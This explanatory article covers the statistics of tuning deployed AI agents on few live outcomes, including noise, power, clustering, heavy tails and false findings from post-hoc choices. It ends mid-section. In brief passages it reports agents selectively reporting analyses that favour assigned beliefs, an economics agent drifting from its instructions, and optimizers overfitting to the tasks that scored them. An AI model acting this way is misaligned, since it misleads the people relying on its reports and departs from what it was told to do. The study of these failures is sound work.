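# Tuning AI agents on small numbers of live outcomes: how to avoid chasing noise

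## What it means to tune a live agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a brokerage account, without a person dictating each step. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, place trades, forecast events and prepare insurance paperwork. Tuning a live agent means changing it after deployment in response to real results. Developers often have only a few results to go on, and the average of a few results varies a good deal by chance, so a developer who reacts to every bad week may often be reacting to chance.

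Developers seldom retrain the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployments through interviews and found that 14 used a model off the shelf. Developers instead change the scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does. Many papers call this the "harness". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, checking routines and control code among its parts. A prompt is the written instruction to the model. A threshold is a number at which the agent's behavior switches, and a gate is a rule that blocks or allows an action. "Do not trade below 70% confidence" is a gate that contains a threshold. All of these are easy to edit, and one edited line can affect every later case.

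According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of an agent always measures the model and the scaffold together. Putting a newer model in an old scaffold therefore also creates a new agent, and the old agent's record may not apply to it.

### The tuning loop

The agent handles a case, and the real result, called the live outcome, comes some time later. For example, the customer accepts the refund or appeals, the trade closes at a profit or a loss, or the predicted event happens or doesn't. Someone reads the outcomes that have come in, usually the bad ones first, and forms a theory of what went wrong. They then make a revision, which may be one change to the scaffold or several released together, and the agent handles more cases. The version in use is the incumbent, and a revised version that might replace it is the candidate.

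Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose developers get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. In three-quarters of their case studies, developers had no benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of versions. One team tuned its agent by hand for each client.

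For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of forecasting bots, all recent prizewinners in a tournament where agents forecast real events without human help. The builders read their bots' output closely during early development. After launch, most looked only when something seemed odd, and one mainly checked the questions on which the bot disagreed sharply with the human crowd. Only two described testing a bot on questions that had already resolved. One of them used 30 to 100 questions, at about a dollar each, and still found the results "really noisy". Another builder tested on 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy". These builders knew about the noise but tuned anyway, partly because a larger test would have used up part of a prize of a few thousand dollars at best.

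A revision can also do harm. One builder in the same study edited a prompt meant to merge several draft forecasts into a consensus. The model instead began producing a new forecast without the research behind the drafts, and this forecast was much worse than the drafts.

In 2025 a person nearly always did the revising. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% of the teams that described how they wrote their prompts did so by hand, with or without a model's help, and 9% used an automated optimizer. The optimizers' share has probably grown since. An optimizer automates the same loop, using a model that reads the records and scores of past cases, proposes a changed scaffold, tests it and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran an optimizer on 45 command-line tasks, used 10 more to choose among its scaffolds, and then tested the chosen one on 34 tasks that the search had not used. The average success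 rate across three models was 63.2% with both the original scaffold and the new one. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its whole scaffold while playing 25 long puzzle games, its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, although each scaffold only had to work for the game in which it was developed. Those games also supply frequent, detailed scores, which most live work does not.

An agent can also revise itself. The trading agent in *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes changes to its own trading rules in a nightly review. The forecasting agent in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) returns to an open question several times and edits its own written guidance between visits. Wei, Gao and colleagues don't wait for the outcome before revising because it mainly shows whether a forecast was right, and gives little help on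 what evidence the agent should have looked for. They use the outcome, when it comes, to check the edits. How often an agent is revised matters more for the problem of noise than who revises it. A person might try two ideas a month on the latest 20 outcomes, while a program could try two hundred on the same 20.

### An agent with 20 outcomes a month

Suppose a company runs an agent that settles refund disputes. The agent succeeds in 60% of its cases over the long run, and 20 cases reach a final result each month, so an average month brings 12 successes and 8 failures. The company doesn't know the 60% rate. It has to guess from the monthly counts alone whether the agent is getting better or worse.

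A trading agent is harder to judge because its outcomes are sums of money, and a few large ones outweigh the rest. Statisticians call such results heavy-tailed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.2% of positions in one live fleet accounted for 74% of the gross loss. If losses that large occurred independently at that rate, about half of all 20-trade months would contain none, and the agent would look much better in those months than it is.

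A forecasting agent gets clear outcomes, but they come late. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) explains that when forecasts have a fixed horizon H, a forecast made at time s yields feedback only at s + H, and later forecasts pile up unresolved in the meantime. If questions resolve after three months and a developer revises the agent on the first of every month, the outcomes that arrive in April are for forecasts made by January's version. April's version gets its first outcomes in July, by which time the developer has released three newer versions.

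### True rates, measured rates and chance

The refund agent's *true rate* is the share of cases it would win over an endless run under unchanged conditions, here 60%. Its *measured rate* is the share it won among the cases at hand: 9 successes in 20 make 45%. The *standard error* gives the typical distance between the two. For a true rate p and n independent cases it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so months at 50% or 70% are not unusual. Since n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. The company would need 80 outcomes, or four months of work, to reduce it to 5.5 points.

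Now suppose the developer releases a revision and decides beforehand to count it as an improvement if the agent wins at least 16 of the next 20 cases. Under the *null hypothesis*, which is the assumption that the revision changed nothing and the true rate is still 60%, the agent would reach 16 wins by luck about 5% of the time. Such a pass is a *false positive*. *Power* is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. If the revision had raised the true rate to 70%, the agent would reach 16 wins only 24% of the time, so the test would usually miss a gain that most teams would welcome. Lowering the threshold to 14 wins raises the power to 61%, but a useless revision then passes 25% of the time, and no other threshold for 20 cases gives both high power and a low false positive rate.

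Anthropic advises teams to begin with only 20 to 50 test tasks because early changes to an agent often have large effects, which are easier to detect. That seems right for an agent that fails most cases because of a broken tool. The advice is much less useful to a team that has already fixed the obvious faults and is looking for a five-point improvement.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Even if nothing is wrong, the refund agent will have a month of 8 or fewer successes about once every 18 months, and the expected count for the following month is still 12. A developer who rewrites the prompt after a month of 8 will therefore probably see the success rate climb from 40% back toward 60%, but it would probably have climbed just as much without the rewrite.

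When two versions are compared, chance affects both results. In an *unpaired* comparison, the versions handle different cases, such as 20 in March for the incumbent and 20 in April for the candidate, and the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. In a *paired* comparison, both versions handle the same cases, so a case that neither can solve doesn't affect the difference. Only the discordant pairs do, which are the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. If two equally good versions disagree on 15% of cases, the standard error of the difference over 20 cases is about 9 points.

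Pairing works for probabilities too. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers two forecasters who answer the same N yes-or-no questions and whose probabilities typically differ by δ (as a root mean square). The difference between their average scores has a standard deviation due to luck of at most δ/√N. Questions on which they give the same probability add nothing to it. For δ = 0.10, the limit is 0.022 after 20 questions and about 0.013 after 64. In the same paper's contest on the 64 matches of a football World Cup, where each match had three possible results, the winner finished 0.002 ahead.

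### How live outcomes differ from benchmark items

A developer with a benchmark can run two versions of an agent on every item, then repeat the whole test. But the items may not resemble real work, in which case good scores create false confidence, as Anthropic warns in its guide. Live outcomes come from real work, but they are much worse for comparing versions.

Usually only one version of an agent handles each live case. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, contrast deployment, where a user judges one result and moves on, with a training gym, where an agent can attempt a task repeatedly and get feedback each time. To measure whether an agent learns on the job, they compare it with a frozen copy of itself on the same stream of tasks. They can make this paired comparison because they constructed the tasks and a simulated user grades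 the work. The refund company has real customers, and a customer who has accepted one settlement won't negotiate a second so that the company can compare versions. Its comparisons are therefore unpaired unless it takes extra steps.

Conditions also change between versions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. The team then rewrote its instructions, gave it tools for tracking customers and stock, and added a second agent to manage it as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the team had also moved to newer models, and the customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits.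 Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of this agent, though someone looking only at the profits might well have credited it with the improvement.

The formula for the standard error assumes that cases are independent, but live cases are often correlated. The month's 20 refund disputes might come from five faulty shipments, with four disputes each, and disputes over the same shipment tend to end the same way. If the correlation within a shipment is 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the 20 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The 20 disputes then provide only as much information as 8 independent cases, and the standard error is 17 points instead of 11. Trades that an agent opens on the same day are correlated in much the same way because they share a market.

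Finally, developers can't rerun live cases. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers commonly give it several attempts at each benchmark task. An agent gets only one attempt at a live refund case, and if it fails, the developer can't tell whether it would fail that case nine times in ten or only rarely. A case that a gate blocks may have no outcome at all. If a developer raises a trading agent's confidence threshold from 60% to 70%, the agent stops making trades between those levels, and its later results don't show whether those trades would have made money.

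## What a few dozen outcomes can show

Before comparing two versions of an agent, a developer can calculate how large a difference would have to be to show up in 20 outcomes. This takes a few minutes and often shows that the planned comparison is too small to show which version is better.

### The rates that fit 12 successes in 20

Suppose the refund agent wins 12 of its 20 cases this month. Its measured rate is 60%, but many true rates could have produced that score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions. The simplest method treats measured rates as if they followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side:

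0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.60 ± 0.215

Miller (2024) recommended intervals of this kind in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most published scores for language models had no error bars. The intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is close to normally distributed. Miller had tests with many questions in mind, and the method can fail badly with 20 cases. It calculates the standard error from the measured rate, so the interval shrinks as that rate approaches 0% or 100%. An agent that wins 19 of 20 cases gets an interval from 85% to 105%. An agent that wins all 20 gets an interval from 100% to 100%, although an agent with a true rate of 90% would win all 20 12% of the time.

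The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For a measured rate p̂, n cases and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

A Bayesian method gives much the same answer. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in, and updates it with the data. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after S successes in N cases the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), here Beta(13, 9). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

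| Method | 12 successes in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 38.5% to 81.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 38.7% to 78.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 38.4% to 78.2% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters for 12 successes, but a developer doesn't know the score beforehand. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, either of which takes a line or two of code. With either interval, 12 wins in 20 could come from an agent that loses most of its disputes or from one that wins three-quarters of them.

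The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one version is better than another. Suppose a revised refund agent wins 14 of its 20 cases the following month. With uniform priors for both versions, the probability that the revision helped is about 74%. That is too high, because a jump of 40 points is quite plausible under a uniform prior. If the company's past revisions typically moved the true rate by about 5 points in either direction, the same two months of data give a 58% probability that the revision helped and an expected gain of one point.

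### The smallest difference a comparison can detect

The test of 16 wins in 20 took the incumbent's 60% rate as known. In practice the company has to measure both versions, and with n outcomes for each, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For significance at the usual 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To reach 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. The smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect is therefore

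δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, δ is 0.43, or 43 points, which is more than an agent at 60% can improve. The formula overstates δ here because it gives both versions the same spread, when results near 100% vary less. Allowing for that lowers the detectable improvement to about 35 points, so the revised agent would have to win roughly 95% of its cases.

The same reasoning gives the number of outcomes needed to detect a change from p₁ to p₂:

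n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 60% to 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or about 350 outcomes per version. Comparing the two versions therefore takes about 700 outcomes, which is almost three years of the company's cases.

| True rate rises from 60% to | Outcomes per version | Time at 20 outcomes a month, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 1,470 | 12 years |
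| 70% | about 350 | almost 3 years |
| 80% | about 80 | 8 months |
| 90% | about 30 | 3 months |

A company could accept weaker evidence. If it tests only for improvement and tolerates a 10% chance of a false positive, it needs about 200 outcomes per version to detect the ten-point gain, or 20 months in all. If the incumbent already has a record of many hundreds of cases and the cases haven't changed in the meantime, the company needs about 180 outcomes from the candidate alone, or nine months. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of outcomes needed further. All these calculations assume that the company looks at the result once, at the end.

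Few changes to a scaffold are large enough to show up in 20 outcomes per version. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The largest gap between one model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, on the harder tasks and with attempts affected by a software defect left out. With those attempts counted as failures, the five models' gaps on the harder tasks ranged from 6 to 20 points. These gaps were between whole designs, such as a single agent working in a loop and a team of planner, actor and rater. Even a 28-point improvement, from 60% to 88%, has only about an even chance of reaching significance with 20 outcomes per version. Rewording a prompt or shifting a threshold would usually have a much smaller effect.

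### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

A small comparison will occasionally reach significance anyway. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed two measures of how misleading such a result is likely to be. The *Type S error rate* (S for sign) is the probability that a significant result is in the wrong direction. The *exaggeration ratio*, which measures Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average size of a significant result divided by the size of the true effect.

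Suppose a revision truly raises the refund agent's rate from 60% to 70%, and the company compares 20 outcomes from each version. The standard error of the difference is 15 points, so a measured difference must be at least 1.96 × 15, or about 29 points, to be significant. Any significant result must therefore either overstate the true 10-point gain about threefold or more, or wrongly show that the revision did harm. The comparison reaches significance about 10% of the time. The average significant difference is 36 points, which is 3.6 times the true gain (the exaggeration ratio), and about 4% of significant results have the wrong sign. If the true gain is only 5 points, the average significant difference is still 36 points, or seven times the true gain, and 18% of significant results have the wrong sign.

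In *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate*, Bob (2026) describes an agent that passed all nine test scenarios with access to more than 130 stored lessons, and six without them. Bob published this as a 33% improvement. In two repeats the next day, the two versions tied at 8 of 9 and then at 7 of 9.

To calculate either error, a developer has to assume a true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumption come from outside the data. Using the measured 36 points would make the test look powerful and the result trustworthy. Even thousands of cases can be too few if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Known influences on the sex ratio are mostly around one point or less. If the true difference were one point,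 a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign about one time in five and would overstate the effect eightfold on average.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures are of little use for designing or interpreting studies. It recommends testing against the smallest effect worth having, and reporting alternatives such as the critical effect size, which is the smallest measured effect that would count as significant. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, also had reservations, and did not typically use the tools directly because he considered significance a bad way to summarize data. Neither objection affects how the measures are calculated. For a developer, the critical effect size is probably the most useful of these numbers, since it takes one multiplication. Here it is 29 points, and if nobody on the team believes the revision could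 have an effect that large, luck accounts for a good deal of any significant result.

### Cases that share a day or a cause

All the sample sizes so far count independent cases. For clustered cases, such as the disputes over five faulty shipments, the *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. The divisor is needed because each case is correlated with m − 1 others, which adds to the variance of the total. All n cases count in full when ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as a single case when ρ is 1.

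More cases from the same clusters add little information. Suppose a trading agent opens five trades on each of four days, with ρ = 0.3. Its 20 trades give as much information as 20/2.2, or about 9, independent trades. If it opened 50 trades on each of those days, its 200 trades would give as much information as about 13 independent ones. That is already close to the limit for four days, which is 4/0.3, or about 13, so the developer needs trades from more days.

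The right value of ρ is hard to guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for two benchmarks. On a mathematics test whose problems are variations on templates, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, ρ was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. This is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample.

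You can't reliably estimate ρ from a month with only a few clusters. When Qiu estimated uncertainty from samples that covered just two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Intervals widened with a value of ρ from earlier results contained it about 95% of the time. The refund company should estimate ρ from past months. If it finds a correlation of 0.5 among groups of four disputes, as in the example of the five shipments, detecting the ten-point gain takes about 880 disputes per version, or more than seven years of cases, instead of 350.

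### Averages that depend on a few trades

Estimating an agent's average profit takes a much larger sample than estimating its success rate when profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose 97% of an agent's trades earn $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, and the other 3% lose $400 each. The agent's true average is a loss of $2.30 per trade (0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 400 = −2.30). But 54% of 20-trade months contain no large loss. In a typical month without one, the average profit is $10 per trade, with a 95% interval from about $1 to $19, so the developer would conclude with some confidence that the agent is profitable.

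The interval is too narrow because the month's trades include none of the losses that cause most of the variation. The developer estimates a standard error of $4.50 from those 20 trades. The true standard error is about $16, and reducing it to $2 would take about 1,300 trades, or five and a half years at this pace. Even that calculation may be unreliable if the losses have no clear upper limit, since the central limit theorem requires a finite variance. The share of winning trades is a steadier measure, but this agent makes money on about two-thirds of its trades and still loses money overall.

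The same thing can happen in tests of agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 across a family of tasks, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. A quick check is to recalculate the comparison without its largest outcome. If the winner changes, there is too little data to choose between the versions.

Measures that play down extreme cases can hide a rise in the total. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, studied a financial research agent whose bill came largely from a few expensive questions. They used its real costs on 18 questions to construct a hypothetical change that made the 12 cheapest questions 30% cheaper and the three most expensive 60% more expensive. The geometric mean of the cost ratios, which weights every question equally, shows a saving of about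 15%, but the total bill rises by 11%.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Live outcomes vary partly because some cases are harder than others and partly because an agent may handle the same case differently on another attempt. The standard error of a success rate already includes both sources of variation. Researchers can measure the second by running the same version on the same tasks several times, and it is large. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it accounts for two-thirds of the variance of a single-attempt score.

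In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 set-ups on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The gap persisted when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to zero. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 1.5 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so for 20 similar tasks it would be about 7.5 points, even if every run used the same 20.

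Longer and more specialized jobs can be even less predictable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate published scientific models under a time limit, with five runs of each configuration. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, slightly more than all the differences between configurations. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's scores on a single office-software task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

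A steady overall score can hide this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an unchanged coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. A developer who rewrote the prompt after reading the transcript of a failed run in one of those 16 scenarios would have been trying to fix a failure that sometimes didn't occur with the original prompt.

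Galeone and colleagues measured this variation in an agent they had neither written nor tuned, then checked whether an optimizer's improvements exceeded it. The agent came with a public benchmark of financial research questions. They ran it unchanged seven times on 18 questions and scored the answers against 149 criteria. In each run the agent met 105 to 123 criteria (70% to 83%), and 15 to 28 criteria changed result from one run to the next. The spread of the seven scores implies that the difference between two unchanged runs has a standard deviation of about 9 criteria.

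An optimizer then revised the agent's prompt, testing each revision with one run on the same 18 questions. It accepted a first revision that gained 7 criteria, well within the normal variation. A second revision brought the score to 130 criteria, above all seven unchanged runs and 14 percentage points higher than the unchanged run the optimizer had started from. The researchers then tested this version on nine questions the optimizer had never seen, running it and the original three times each. The original met 54, 56 and 61 of 90 criteria. The revised agent's gain was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

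In a separate session, the optimizer targeted cost instead. On the same nine questions, the resulting agent cost 34% as much as the original, with an interval from 22% to 58%. The total bills of consecutive unchanged runs had differed by at most 17%. Nine questions were therefore enough to establish a saving of that size, though too few to distinguish an accuracy gain of seven points from a loss of five.

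## How choices made after seeing results create false findings

A 5% false positive rate applies when the developer decided what to compare before seeing the outcomes. But developers usually read the month's failures, notice something, and then choose which cases and which measure to check it with. If different outcomes would have led them to a different check, the true false positive rate is higher than 5%, even if they ran only one check.

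### How a single test can mislead

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) makes this argument about psychology research. Let y be the data, and let φ stand for all the choices in an analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes the test statistic T(y; φ), and the usual error rates apply. A researcher who fishes for a result runs the test with many values of φ and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a case they considered much more common, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one on different data.

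A false positive rate describes what would happen over many repetitions with new data. If the researcher would have tested something else in some of those repetitions, the rate has to include the false positives from those tests too. The researcher won't notice the problem, because each choice looks like the only sensible one given the data at hand.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women near peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy said they set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would have fitted the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy also compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, and both studies found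 significant results.

Gelman and Loken argue that what researchers would have done with other data matters because a p-value is a statement about other data: it is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. They admit that criticizing researchers on this basis might seem unfair. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman adds that choices made while cleaning the data count as much as those made while analyzing it.

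### How quickly false positives multiply

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure this effect in *False-Positive Psychology*. They generated 15,000 random samples for each scenario, usually with two groups of 20 observations and no real difference between the groups. They counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice could find a difference significant at the 5% level.

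| Choice left open | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" uses a real experiment to show how such choices can produce an impossible finding. 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another song, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.04). A song can't change a listener's age. The first description of the experiment left out a third song, about a dozen other questions the students were asked, and repeated checks for significance as the data came in. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's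 father, without which p was 0.33.

The 61% rate applies to those four choices and doesn't carry over directly to agents. But the refund company also has 20 observations per group when it compares one month with the next, and its developer has at least as many choices.

### The choices in tuning an agent

**Which failures count.** *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that a single failed run can combine a random slip, such as a one-time tool timeout, with a real defect in the scaffold. Someone has to decide whether the failure counts against the version. A developer who decides case by case after reading the transcripts can easily be more lenient with a version they like, without noticing. A fixed rule prevents this. In their tests of automatic optimizers, Wang, Zhu and colleagues scored every crashed sandbox and every timeout as a failure, which is harsh but treats every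 version the same way.

**Which cases to excuse as unusual.** A developer may excuse a failure because the case seems unrepresentative, such as a customer who forged a receipt or a day when the market crashed. Simmons and colleagues found that roughly 30 psychology articles used different cutoffs for discarding reaction times as too fast, including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Each cutoff is defensible, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps. The refund company's test requires 16 wins in 20, or 80%, and a useless revision passes it 5% of the time. If the developer may exclude up to three failures after reading them, 14 wins are enough, because 14 of the remaining 17 is 82%, and a useless revision passes 25% of the time.

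The developer could choose a window that counts outcomes since the release, since the last model update, or over the latest 20 cases. For a trading agent, moving the start of the window by a day can exclude the one loss that determines the average.

**Which metric to use.** A refund dispute might count as a success if the customer accepts the first offer, nobody appeals, or the payout stays below some amount. A revision with no real effect will still often score better on at least one of these by chance.

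If you choose which subgroup gets a new rule after seeing the results, you may be responding to chance. Suppose the 20 disputes each month divide evenly into four types. Even if nothing changes, at least one type will show a rise of 40 points or more (two extra wins in five) in about half of all month-to-month comparisons. *When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong* (Bob, 2026) gives a real example. Bob, an AI agent that runs about 50 work sessions a day, used 571 graded sessions to work out which model, task and weekday gave the best results, but most of the groups had only 10 to 30 sessions. When Bob checked the resulting rules against 1,296 sessions from the latest 12 days, the model ranked second-worst was the best, and Thursday's advantage had shrunk from 0.29 to 0.05 grade points. Some of the change may be real, since the system kept evolving, but groups that small would produce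 reversals like this anyway.

### Five reasonable choices and a useless edit

Suppose the refund company changes its prompt on April 1, and the change has no effect. The agent wins 12 of 20 disputes in March and 12 of 20 in April. The developer, who expected an improvement, looks more closely and applies every decision to both months.

| Decision | March | April | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 12/20 (60%) | 12/20 (60%) | 0 points |
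| Drop disputes hit by an outage of the payment system | 12/20 (60%) | 12/18 (67%) | +7 |
| Drop a customer who forged a receipt | 12/20 (60%) | 12/17 (71%) | +11 |
| Skip the first week of each month, when old and new cases overlap | 9/16 (56%) | 11/13 (85%) | +28 |
| Count an appeal as a success if the customer finally accepts the first offer | 10/16 (62.5%) | 12/13 (92%) | +30 |
| Look only at damaged goods, the subject of the edit | 4/8 (50%) | 7/7 (100%) | +50 |

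The last difference is significant by the normal approximation (p = 0.03). Each of the five decisions is honest, and a team could sensibly adopt any of them as a standing policy. Applying them to both months doesn't remove the bias, because the developer found the reasons for them in April's failures. If the agent had won the disputes during the outage, nobody would have thought of dropping them. Five yes-or-no decisions allow 32 different analyses, but the developer didn't need to try them all, because each step looked like an improvement on the one before.

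A colleague who reviewed only the final comparison would probably approve it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but told them to hold opposite beliefs, for example that immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The reported results leaned toward the agents' assigned beliefs. They still did, by a smaller margin, after the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that there was nothing to find. An independent AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample.

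The agents' logs show that the two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round. They moved apart over the next nine rounds because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and they moved further apart when each agent chose which analysis to report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou assigned the agents their beliefs, but a developer who has just written a revision usually believes it works too. An analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a developer who asks a coding agent whether a revision worked can get many defensible answers in an afternoon.

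### Outcomes that suggested a revision cannot also test it

The simplest protection is never to count the outcomes that suggested a revision as evidence that it works. Suppose a developer reads April's eight failures and writes a prompt that would have prevented three of them. Running the new prompt on April's cases will probably produce about 15 wins, but the developer wrote it to win three of those cases, so the score is weak evidence of how the prompt will perform in May.

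The rule also applies to the "before" figure. Suppose the developer finds the type of dispute with the worst record in April, adds a rule for it, and then compares that type's results in May with its results in April. May's outcomes are new, but April's were the reason for choosing that type. If there are four types with five disputes each, and all have a true win rate of 60%, the worst type in a month wins 38% of its disputes on average. The following month, that type wins 60% on average even if the new rule does nothing, because of regression to the mean, so a useless rule appears to gain 22 points. Comparing May with the type's record from months before April removes this bias.

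Experiments with optimizers support the rule. The financial research agent that Galeone and colleagues tuned gained 14 points on the questions used for tuning but only 1.5 points on new ones. The optimizers that Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested raised the average success rate by 2.1 points when they developed and scored scaffolds on the same tasks, but did not raise it on separate tasks. Even the 2.1-point gain is small enough to be noise. Still, these systems commonly use the same tasks to develop changes and to score them. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit scaffolds and rewards each edit by its results on the same tasks that revealed the failures. It lists rewards based on unseen tasks as future work.

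In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) had a coding agent search for a better way to combine 23 economists' forecasts of euro area growth. The agent could edit one file, a fixed program scored each version, and the loop kept a version only if it beat the best so far. A log recorded every attempt. Three independent searches made a total of 661 attempts. After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025, which had not been in the agent's workspace, and scored the final methods on them once.

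| | Error relative to a simple average, search period | Error relative to a simple average, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| Search 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Search 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three searches found large gains on the data they used, but only two of the gains held up on other data, at less than half their original size. The search scores didn't predict which gain would fail, since the third method had scored better than the first. The two remaining gains are also uncertain, because 36 quarters were too few for either to reach significance, and the model may have learned something about those years in training. The log also shows that the agent drifted from its instructions, which were to tune one method without combining it with others. As progress slowed in each search, the agent moved toward other ways of combining the forecasts.

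### Fixes for failures that never happened

The rule against double use assumes that a failure occurred. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what an optimizer does when there is no failure. They showed models records of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards, which are scaffold rules that repair or block moves. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule", but its only real target was an illegal castling move that could not occur in the game unless the researchers inserted it by hand.

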